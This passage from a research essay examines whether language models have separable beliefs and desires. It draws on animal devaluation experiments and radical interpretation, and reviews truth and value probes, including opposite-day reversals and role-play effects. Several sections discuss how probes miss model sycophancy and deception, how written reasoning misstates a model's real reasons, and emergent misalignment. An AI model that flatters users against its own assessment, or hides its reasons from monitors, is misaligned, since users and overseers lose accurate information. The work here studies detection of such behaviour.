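Suppose the people in the office stop liking coffee, so serving it no longer earns anything. The planning robot might discover this by serving a cup from someone's flask. It will then set the value of coffee to zero and press B on its next visit to the machine. The scoring robot will press A again, because serving from the flask didn't change its score for that button. Each unrewarded press cuts the score by a tenth, so it takes five presses to bring it below 3. If a technician swaps the drinks and puts up a sign, the planning robot can change its beliefs about the buttons without changing its values for the drinks.

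The scoring robot's score of 5 does not break down into a belief and a desire. The score would also average 5 if button A gave a drink worth 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise. A researcher would find no belief inside this robot about what the button dispenses, however good the tools.

Few real systems are this simple. Even the scoring robot has to recognise the machine, so it represents something about how things are, though not what its actions lead to. A network that learns scores may learn more than scores if its training is varied. If the drinks' values and the buttons' wiring changed independently from day to day, and the network could see both, it would have to use both to score the buttons well. Keeping separate records of them would be an efficient way to do this. The theorem by Richens and colleagues similarly shows that an agent competent at many assigned goals must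 carry information about what its actions lead to.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists wanted to tell these designs apart in animals, whose scores they could not read. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then fed the rats pellets without any pressing and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds, these rats ate fewer pellets than a comparison group that had also been made ill, but not after eating pellets. These rats also pressed the lever less when they returned to it, at a point when it delivered nothing.

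The lever had to be empty during the test. If it had delivered pellets, the rats could have learned by trial and error that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Because they had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked, they could only press less by combining what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. A rat with only a stored score for pressing would have kept pressing as much as before.

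Other experiments use two levers to check that the animal has not just become less active. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press each lever for a different food and then ate their fill of one. When neither lever delivered food, they pressed that food's lever less than the other one.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a companion test for belief, in which an animal learns to press for food and then receives the food whether or not it presses. The food is as good as before, but pressing no longer affects whether it comes, and the animal presses less. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines goal-directed action by both knowledge of what an action causes and the value of the result. Passing both tests comes close to the double dissociation that would show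 separate beliefs and desires in a network.

One animal can use both designs at once. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats kept pressing a lever for a food that researchers had paired with illness, but went to the food tray less often. The pressing had become a habit, while the visits to the tray still depended on the food's value. Longer training tends to turn actions into habits. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less for a devalued food. A network could likewise plan some outputs and produce others from something like stored scores.

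An agent may also ignore a change in value, and so fail the test, because its separate record of value is out of date. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. When experimenters made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, they did not work harder for the sugar water until they had drunk some while thirsty. They apparently had to learn its value in that state by drinking it.

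Passing the test also doesn't show that belief and desire are represented in different places. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* presents a computer model of the brain circuits involved. In the model, the sight of the lever activates a representation of the food, and the strength of that activation depends on how hungry the animal is. A single representation therefore encodes both what the outcome is and its current value.

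A researcher could adapt these tests to the café assistant by telling it that this owner hates praise and loves hearing about flaws. An assistant that flatters in order to please should turn critical. If training only left it with a high score for praising plans, it will probably keep praising. In that case it would not be mistaken about the plan, but it would have no aim in praising it. Smolin and Wilder found that strong language models adjust their decisions when people spell out new stakes, but an unstated tendency left by training may be less flexible.

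### Conditions for a belief and for a desire

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) provides assumptions of the kind Armstrong asks for, at least for belief. It proposes that an internal state is more like a belief the better it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state should usually be right about things the model ought to know. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. A probe that seems to detect what the model thinks is true might instead detect what is easy to verify online, or what most Westerners believe.

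Coherence means that the state respects logic and probability, and stays the same when someone rewords a sentence. Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a model should not be confident both that the number is even and that it is odd. Coherence alone is not enough either, because a record of what is true in an imaginary world would be just as coherent.

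Uniformity means that researchers can read the state the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly for practical reasons. If a method works only on subjects where researchers already know what the model believes, they can't learn anything new from it. A model could have beliefs that it stores differently for each subject, and better tools might find a pattern in these too.

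"Use" means that the model relies on the state as an agent relies on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone who wants to stay dry in the rain asks whether to bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend the newspaper instead.

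This example works because the prompt states the goal. In general, Herrmann and Levinstein expect a model to do better at its tasks as its beliefs become truer. But they point out that this applies to both a deceiver and an honest speaker, who would behave quite differently. A researcher therefore needs some idea of what a model wants in order to check whether it is using a belief.

Each condition suggests a counterpart for desire.

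| Condition | For a belief | Possible counterpart for a desire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Matches facts the model ought to know | Matches the model's choices when it is certain what each option will bring |
| Coherence | Respects logic and probability, and survives rewording | Ranks outcomes consistently, values a gamble at the average of its prizes, and survives rewording |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it the same way in every subject | Puts different kinds of outcome, such as pleasing a user and being accurate, on one scale |
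| Use | Guides action whatever the goal | Moves the model towards an outcome by whatever means it believes will work |

For desires, the counterpart of accuracy is the weakest. Researchers can check a belief against the world, but they can check a desire only against the model's choices, which also depend on its beliefs. Telling the model exactly what each choice will lead to removes this problem only if the model believes what it is told. The counterpart of use is more promising, because it distinguishes a desire from a habit. If researchers strengthen a desire to please the owner, the assistant should praise the plan when it thinks praise will please and criticise it when it thinks criticism will. A state that produced praise in both cases would cause flattery but would not be a desire to please.

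### Keeping a log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets researchers the more ambitious goal of recovering a system's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief and desire towards whole propositions such as "the café will fail". Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or a ban on doing so. Even the full proposition doesn't show which attitude the system has towards it, because a system that represents a war might believe that one has broken out or have one as its goal.

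Chalmers calls his central challenge thought logging. One system would read the internals of another and list its attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and finally the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the active attitudes, or the most important ones.

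Current tools are better at finding beliefs than goals. To train a probe for beliefs, researchers can often label examples using facts about the world, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

Sparse autoencoders avoid the need for such examples. These networks learn to break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once, but researchers then have to work out what each feature is. One feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers notes that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may mark a trait rather than a goal. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this is an unreliable log because it often leaves out or misstates the real reasons for the answer.

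Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers could not interpret such states correctly without studying behaviour in many different settings. One of their reasons is that a state might be an acceptance instead of a belief. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Similarly, an assistant helping to write a loan application might accept that the café plan is sound. Acceptances can be accurate, largely coherent and present across many topics, and they guide action, so they can meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with what is at stake, so researchers have to change both the evidence and the stakes to tell them apart.

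Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists studied how the fish process signals by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they looked at how the fish catch prey, they realised that such broad signals are mainly communication, while prey produce narrow ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

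This is a strong argument against reading a network's internals without studying its behaviour, but not against looking inside at all. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can contribute, though they expect behaviour to matter more. Their test would be more informative with a probe attached. If the probe's reading for "this plan is sound" fell when the owner's life savings were at stake, although the evidence had not changed, the probe would probably be reading an acceptance rather than a belief. Smolin and Wilder's results give some behavioural evidence of real beliefs, since strong models' degrees of belief seem to stay steady when the stakes change.

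The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises a deeper problem for thought logging. If several sets of attitudes fit a system equally well, there may be no single correct log, and what any log contains will depend on choices the interpreter made in advance.

### Radical interpretation

Philosophers call this problem radical interpretation. David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and desires, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody can do this for a person, because nobody has all the facts about a brain. Chalmers points out that the puzzle is more realistic for AI systems, since researchers can know almost everything about the computations these systems perform.

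In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson criticise a well-known strategy for solving the puzzle. The interpreter infers someone's preferences from their choices, then uses a theorem from decision theory to derive their credences and utilities. Lewis and Donald Davidson both admired a theorem for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which people have preferences between pieces of news. Each piece of news has a probability and a desirability, but the preferences determine only the product of the two.

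Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine a woman called Karla who would welcome either of two pieces of news. One is that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London in December. The other is the same, except that the snow will be in Copenhagen. Here are two sets of attitudes she might have.

| | London | Copenhagen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, first set | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Desirability, first set | 2 | 4 |
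| Probability, second set | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Desirability, second set | 1.43 | 2.22 |
| Product in both sets | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The next pair of rows comes from multiplying each probability in the top pair by 1 + 0.2u, where u is the original desirability, and dividing the desirability by the same amount. This calculation also preserves all of Karla's other preferences if learning nothing new has a desirability of zero and nothing she considers is as bad as −5. But the two sets of numbers differ on whether she thinks the news about London or the news about Copenhagen is more likely to be true.

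Decision theorists have ways to remove this ambiguity, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that a radical interpreter can't use them. Savage's theory requires preferences about impossible acts, such as one with the same result whether or not a meteorite wipes out humanity. James Joyce adds facts about which of two propositions a person considers more likely, but an interpreter can't learn these from choices. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". Offering Karla the two meals would not show which conditional she prefers.

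In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott replies that Lewis never meant to derive beliefs and desires from choices alone. On Elliott's reading, Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are inner physical states, which an interpreter identifies by their typical causes and effects. Experience changes them, and they produce intentions, which produce behaviour. An interpreter may describe a state by credences P and utilities U only if any evidence e would change it into a state that has credences updated on e and the same utilities U, and that causes whatever behaviour then has the highest expected utility.

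This requirement covers evidence the agent never receives. A man can be afraid of clowns all his life without meeting one, because he would have run if he had seen one. So the interpreter has far more information than a record of choices provides.

Even this leaves some ambiguity. Suppose that clouds are three times as likely on rainy days as on dry ones, and Anna and Tom both see clouds. Anna's credence in rain rises from 0.2 to about 0.43, and Tom's rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella is now about −4.3 for Anna and −3 for Tom, and that of taking it is about −0.57 for Anna and −0.4 for Tom. Tom's expected utility is 0.7 times Anna's for these and every other option, so they still rank all their options the same way.

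Lewis accepted that several interpretations could fit equally well, and added "principles of humanity" to choose between them. These are presumptions about what someone could reasonably believe and want. For example, an interpreter should not attribute a basic craving for a saucer of mud to anyone. If it has rained on one day in five, the same principles favour a credence of 0.2 over 0.5. In a network, a researcher might find the number 0.2 itself, and see that it follows the frequency of past rain and affects decisions about both laundry and picnics. These findings would be much better evidence of a credence than anything in Anna's choices, although they would still rely on the assumption that beliefs tend to follow the evidence.

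Lewis also judged a state by the role it typically plays in creatures of the same kind. Karl can believe he is a fool, even if his own behaviour suggests otherwise, because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most people. This is a good reason to try probes on the café assistant. A researcher could find the state that carries the model's assessments in ordinary cases, where the model has no reason to flatter anyone, then read that state while the model praises the plan. The method would fail if training had given the state a different role in conversations with hopeful users. A language model's "kind" is also unclear, since it could be the same network in other conversations or other networks with the same design.

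### States that are both belief and desire

Elliott notes that Lewis often treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit and left open how it divides into parts. A network could therefore satisfy Lewis's account without storing beliefs and desires separately. Some philosophers go further and hold that wanting something just is believing it good. If they are right, researchers should not expect to find beliefs cleanly separated from desires everywhere.

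In 1988 Lewis argued against a precise version of this idea, on which the strength of a desire for something always equals the agent's credence that it is good. Suppose the café assistant has a credence of 0.5 in each of two independent claims, "the owner will be pleased" and "it is good for the owner to be pleased". It then learns that at least one of them is true. This rules out only cases in which pleasing the owner is not good, so its credence that pleasing the owner is good rises to 2/3. But in Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of pleasing the owner is an average over the cases in which the owner is pleased, and none of those have been ruled out. The desire therefore stays at 0.5 and no longer equals the credence.

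The argument assumes that the agent is rational and that the value of each complete outcome stays fixed as it learns. Some defenders of the idea reject the second assumption. The argument also doesn't address how a network stores its states. A network that rarely encountered cases in which belief and desire diverge might do well enough in training with one state for both. If almost every plan in the café assistant's training was either sound and welcome or unsound and unwelcome, the assistant may have a single state that stands for "sound" and also makes it give praise. Training on unsound plans that their owners love would favor the development of two separate states.

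## Probing for what a model takes to be true

A truth probe is a linear probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. If it picked up what a model takes to be true, it could reveal the café assistant's own opinion of the plan.

### Building a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use what is now the usual method. They give a language model, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 1,594 short statements that are easy to check, half true and half false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." For each statement, they record the residual stream at the final full stop, the only position that can reflect the whole sentence.

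Each of the model's 32 layers supplies a vector of 4,096 numbers for every statement. For each layer, the researchers subtract the average vector, then use 1,116 of the statements to fit a weight vector w so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · h))

is close to 1 when the centred activation h comes from a true statement and close to 0 when it comes from a false one. A score w · h of 3 gives a p of about 0.95, and a score of −3 gives about 0.05. The fitted w is that layer's truth direction.

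They test the probe on the remaining 478 statements. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0.

The value p is the probe's estimate of a statement's label, not the model's credence in the statement. The labels are always true or false, so if the activations for the two labels lie far apart, training will push p towards 0 or 1 even when the model's credence is only fairly high.

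### Early successes and failures

People can only label statements whose truth they already know. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "the plan is sound" and "the plan is not sound". The probe gives one a probability p⁺ and the other a probability p⁻, and training adjusts the probe to reduce

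loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that outputs 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues also normalised the two groups of activations separately, so that the probe would not simply detect the word "not". Their probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

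But nothing in the loss refers to truth. A probe gets zero loss if it outputs 1 for whichever statement in a pair has some feature and 0 for the other, whatever the feature is. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved this in 2023 and showed that probes do learn features other than truth in practice. They took film reviews and added a made-up opinion from a character called Alice about whether each review was positive. The probes often picked up Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

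Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark returned to labelled statements in 2023 and found that a truth direction fitted on one subject often worked on others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier given only the words of each statement. After training on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers, this classifier got 49% right on statements about what Spanish words mean. Marks and Tegmark's probes got 97% right for both Llama 2 models they tested, so the probes can't have been relying on wording alone.

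A probe's accuracy depends heavily on the mix of statements it is trained on. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" statements, the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model got 7% right and the one for the 70-billion-parameter model got 55%. The smaller model's probe had probably learned to detect that the first number was bigger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false.

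Negation causes similar trouble. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, the philosophers who proposed the four conditions for belief, rebuilt an earlier truth probe and tested it on statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Most versions did worse than chance, and adding some negated statements to the training data did not help much. A probe could fail this way if it detected only that two names belong together. It would correctly give "Paris is in France" a high score, but it would also give one to "Paris is not in France".

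Poulis and colleagues find that how well a probe classifies negated statements depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities have an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, but probes in the middle layers classify both well. The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers of an older model.

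### Five things a probe might read

Even a probe that copes with negation might be reading something other than the model's beliefs.

| What the probe may read | A result that would point to it |
| --- | --- |
| The truth | The probe is right about a sum that the model gets wrong |
| The model's belief | The probe makes the same mistakes as the model |
| What most people say | The probe gives a high score to a popular myth that the model knows is false |
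| A character's belief | The probe gives a high score to a claim that only the character accepts |
| The answer called for here | The probe's scores reverse when the user asks for wrong answers |

On simple facts about cities, all five usually agree, so a probe can do very well whichever one it reads.

The last possibility already involves the model's aim, because which answer is called for depends on what the model is trying to do. Developers train assistants to answer ordinary questions correctly, so an internal record meaning "this is the thing to say" will match the truth on most of the statements researchers use to train probes. But with a hopeful café owner, the model might record "the plan is sound" as the thing to say even if it believes otherwise. A probe that reads this record would give the statement a high score, and the researcher would conclude that the assistant had honestly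 misjudged the plan when it was actually flattering the owner.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tests whether probes track the truth or the model's own verdict. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, several times each. Lu took one right and one wrong answer to each question and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. The useful cases were right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. A probe that tracks truth should rank the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones, and a probe that tracks the model's opinion should do the reverse.

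Lu fitted directions using only correctness labels, then tested them on the other subject. In all eight tests, the directions ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.87. This is encouraging for researchers looking for beliefs, because they can label statements by the truth and still get a direction closer to the model's opinion.

However, the direction may reflect commitment to an answer more than belief in it. Lu recorded the activations before asking for a verdict, so the probe can't have been reading the verdict itself, but the verdict is still something the model says and could depend on what the model is trying to do. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answers and then froze it. After the user replied, the probe's readings moved with whichever answer the model kept. That would happen if the model had been persuaded, but also if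 it had only settled on what to say.

### Other people's beliefs

The café assistant also has to represent what the owner believes, and a probe might read that by mistake. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, study how models keep a character's belief separate from reality. They give models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They copy small parts of the activations from one prompt into another to find which parts control the answer.

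One component stores the colour without marking whose view it is. The researchers trained a small set of directions to change the model's answers about Anna's belief, and the same directions were about 90% as effective at changing its answers about reality. Another component acts at the end of the question and selects which colour to report. When the researchers copied this component from a text about someone's belief about another object, the model always switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was. It never gave the colour from the other text.

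There is also a separate selector for reality. Removing the belief selector from OLMo 2 7B, an open model, cut its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero. Removing the reality selector cut its accuracy on questions about the facts from 100% to 2%. Removing either one barely affected accuracy on the other kind of question.

Models can also infer a character's beliefs when the text doesn't state them. In another test, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen 2.5 7B's answer about her belief 99% of the time. Earlier work by Prakash and colleagues had traced this to a "lookback", in which the model reaches the question and then retrieves the action the character saw.

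These results also show how a probe could mislead. In one model, Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the colour word, and it classified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. But the component at that word that controls the model's answer does not depend on which clause the colour came from. "Reality" here also means only what the text says is real, which a model can track without believing that there is a cup.

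### Opposite day

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind directly tested whether a truth probe tracks the answer the context calls for. Their study, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly uses Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They trained a probe on the activations at the answer word to predict whether the answer was factually correct.

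To follow the probe through a conversation, they used a margin score,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the false one. If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores swap, it subtracts 5. A negative total means that the probe is, on the whole, treating false answers as factual.

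The researchers then told the model it was opposite day and to give the opposite of the real answer. The margin fell sharply after this instruction and turned negative after a couple of examples. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. The model followed the instruction, and its accuracy on general facts dropped from 99% to 12%. It had presumably not forgotten the facts, since it needed them to give the opposite answers. The probe had therefore been measuring something closer to the answer the prompt called for than to what the model took to be true.

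Lampinen and colleagues then trained a better probe by adding opposite-day versions of the training questions. They still labelled the answers by the facts, so the probe's direction had to work in both settings. They applied this probe while replaying two longer conversations to the model. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

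The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, and the model still answered 95% of them correctly. But on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the margin turned negative. The model's answers changed too, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on questions about chakras and from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness.

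The effect was similar when Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation instead of receiving a script. It was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. CCS was no more robust. Of 100 attempts, 70 produced a probe at least 90% accurate on general questions with no conversation beforehand, but after a conversation even these often did worse than chance on them. Steering can fail in the same way, since a push that made the model say "yes" more often at the start made it say "no" more often after the chakra conversation.

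### A change of belief or a change of role

One explanation for the reversal is that the conversation changed what the model takes to be true. People who talk themselves into strange views usually keep their general knowledge.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model changed roles. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the probe's readings swing back and forth as the model plays each side. It would be odd for a belief to change with every speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect when the user had requested them and they were plainly fiction. After an extra exchange in which the model reviewed the chakra conversation and criticised its own replies, the readings moved part of the way back.

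The better probe may also have been less robust than it looks. On opposite day, both sides know that the answers are insincere, so a probe that learns to ignore the insincerity might be tracking what the speaker sincerely believes. If the speaker is a chatbot character that thinks it is a god, such a probe would track the character's belief.

If the model's belief has really changed, the new belief should survive a challenge and affect the model's reasoning about other things. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) test this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with characters such as Darwin, who would have accepted some claims now known to be false, for example that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They rescaled a truth probe so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, then measured how far training Llama 3.3 70B moved these false claims towards 1. They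 also asked the model to defend the claims and to answer questions that depended on them.

| Training | Shift in the probe | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples of answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is the effect that made a model malicious after it was trained on insecure code, but here the training data was bad medical advice. In that row, the shift is measured on false claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse those responsible for them, while the percentages cover a wider range of falsehoods. This training also rotated the truth direction, so the researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model.

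Telling the model to be Darwin changed what it said but had little effect on its probe scores. A model can therefore play a role without representing the character's errors as true, and some kinds of training change what it represents as true more than role-play does. Probe scores also partly matched the model's behaviour on individual claims. The model defended about 27% of claims scoring one standard deviation above the average, but only about 7% of those scoring one standard deviation below.

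Telling a model to play a character had much less effect in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment than replaying a conversation had in Lampinen's. The difference may come from the models or the probes. But the chatbot in Lampinen's scripts had also spent several turns asserting the claims that the probe then tested, whereas a description of Darwin commits the model to very little. This would explain the difference if probes partly measure commitment to an answer, as the work on self-judgement suggests they might. On this evidence, a change of role explains Lampinen's reversals better than a change of belief does. A change of belief, at least for the new character, is more plausible after deep training.

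### Competing answers

A probe gives one number for each statement, but a model may be weighing two answers. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) try to track both answers. In one example, the prompt cites Encyclopaedia Britannica for the false claim that Fiat, rather than Nissan, makes the Infiniti QX, then asks who makes the car. The model reasons in writing before it answers.

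The researchers read the activations with a tool called Patchscopes. They take the activation h from one layer and one position in the model's reasoning and insert it into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the activation for "x". The model continues this text, and the researchers check whether it mentions Nissan or Fiat. They repeat this at several insertion layers and define

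ψ(h, b) = 1 if answer b appears in any of the continuations, and 0 otherwise.

The "belief dominance" of an answer is the average of ψ over all the layers and positions examined. Subtracting the false answer's dominance from the true answer's shows which is higher.

For Gemma 3 27B, the typical difference on factual questions was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false claim. It fell to −0.22 when the prompt attributed the claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 when it cited a reliable source. Mentioning the false answer in a harmless sentence reduced the difference only to 0.34, so repeating a word doesn't fully explain the effect. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference moved in the same directions, but the true answer stayed ahead of the false one.

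To test whether these representations drive the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly while the model reasoned. They then measured the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers. Across both models and two kinds of question, the gap moved in the intended direction in 67 to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is decent evidence that the representations affect the decision, but any movement in the right direction counted as a success, even if the model gave the same answer as before.

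It is less clear that the representations are beliefs. Telling Gemma to treat the user as authoritative lowered the difference further, to −0.49. That instruction is more about which answer to give than about who makes the car, so belief dominance seems to depend on the answer the prompt calls for as well as on evidence. The measurement also covers the model's written reasoning, where an activation may encode "Fiat" simply because the model is discussing Fiat.

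### How well truth probes generalise now

Truth probes are now very good at simple facts, including negated ones, but they become unreliable when a model has to work something out. In Poulis and colleagues' tests, probes trained on simpler statements failed on ones like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. Training on five-city lists raised this to 0.82, so the model did contain some information about truth, but in a different form. Probes had similar trouble with sums involving two or three operations.

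The wording of the prompt also affects the truth direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement, and probes trained on bare statements then failed at some layers. A probe trained on plain sentences may therefore be unreliable in conversations.

Perpendicular directions don't always mean separate representations, though. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out that activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Take the perpendicular probes (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the first activation has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, both probes' scores depend mostly on the first activation, and they have a correlation of (100 − 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.98. A similarity measure that accounts for these differences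 in variance explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between subjects, while the ordinary angle explained 56%.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind generally worked well on the others, but nearly all failed on a test of flattery that closely resembles the café problem. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B science and maths questions, then asked again after the user claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and stated an answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, probes trained on ordinary truths could barely distinguish the switch from an honest answer, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

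Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its real belief and the switch as a lie. But a mathematician's opinion is also evidence about mathematics, and an unsure model should give it some weight. In some cases the model may have sincerely changed its mind, and the probe would then be right not to flag a lie. In others, the model may still believe its first answer while the probe detects the answer the user wants to hear.

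Another of their tests separates literal truth from what the user expects. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user wants false statements and true ones break the agreement. If the expected answer is scored as correct, a probe that tracked only literal truth should get nearly all of these statements wrong, and one that tracked only the expected answer should get nearly all of them right. Probes trained on ordinary truths again did little better than chance, so they may be tracking a mixture of the two.

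Training a model to be an assistant seems to make flattery harder to detect. A probe trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on the flattery test before this training and 0.62 after it. A probe trained on every kind of example at once did well on all of them, including flattery. But training such a probe requires examples of flattery that have already been identified by other means, and Ying and colleagues warn that it may still miss new kinds of deception.

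Even when a probe reads a model's belief correctly, a mismatch between that belief and the model's answer does not prove a hidden aim. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models before and after their training as assistants. In every model, probes could tell almost perfectly whether negated statements were true, but several models did not use this information in their answers until they were trained as assistants. Those models had no evident reason to mislead anyone. Similarly, a café assistant that represents the plan as weak but calls it sound might be flattering the owner, or it might have failed to use what it knows.

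## Probing for preferences and values

A model can represent a value without holding it. To write a convincing swindler, a language model has to represent what honesty is and which of the swindler's remarks violate it. So a probe that detects honesty in the model's activations may show only that the model represents the concept, not that the model favours honesty.

### Knowing what a value is

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of ten values, including equality, curiosity and discipline, in six open models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each value, they collected 800 short passages, half about the value and half unrelated to it. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from each open model's activations.

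The probes also worked on text very different from these passages. Each probe scored stories about its own value higher than stories about the other values, and did the same for written reasoning behind decisions. A story can show curiosity without using the word, for example by describing children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic.

Steering along a probe's direction also affected decisions. When the researchers strengthened the equality direction, a model was more likely to judge that an ambiguous event had to do with equality and to choose the option that favoured equality. Its judgements about abstract passages didn't change, perhaps because they were already close to a firm yes or no.

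So these representations can influence what a model does, but this doesn't show that the model favours equality when nobody is steering it. Strengthening any concept might make a model more likely to choose the option that matches it. A model playing a tyrant would also need to represent equality to choose against it.

Another approach is to ask models what they value and check whether their other judgements agree. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) did this with 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and paired them with everyday scenarios. "Probing" here means asking questions, not reading activations. In the scenario for a question about the importance of family, someone's spouse suggests taking in their elderly parents, and the person either prepares a room or proposes an assisted living facility. The models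 rated how much they favoured each action.

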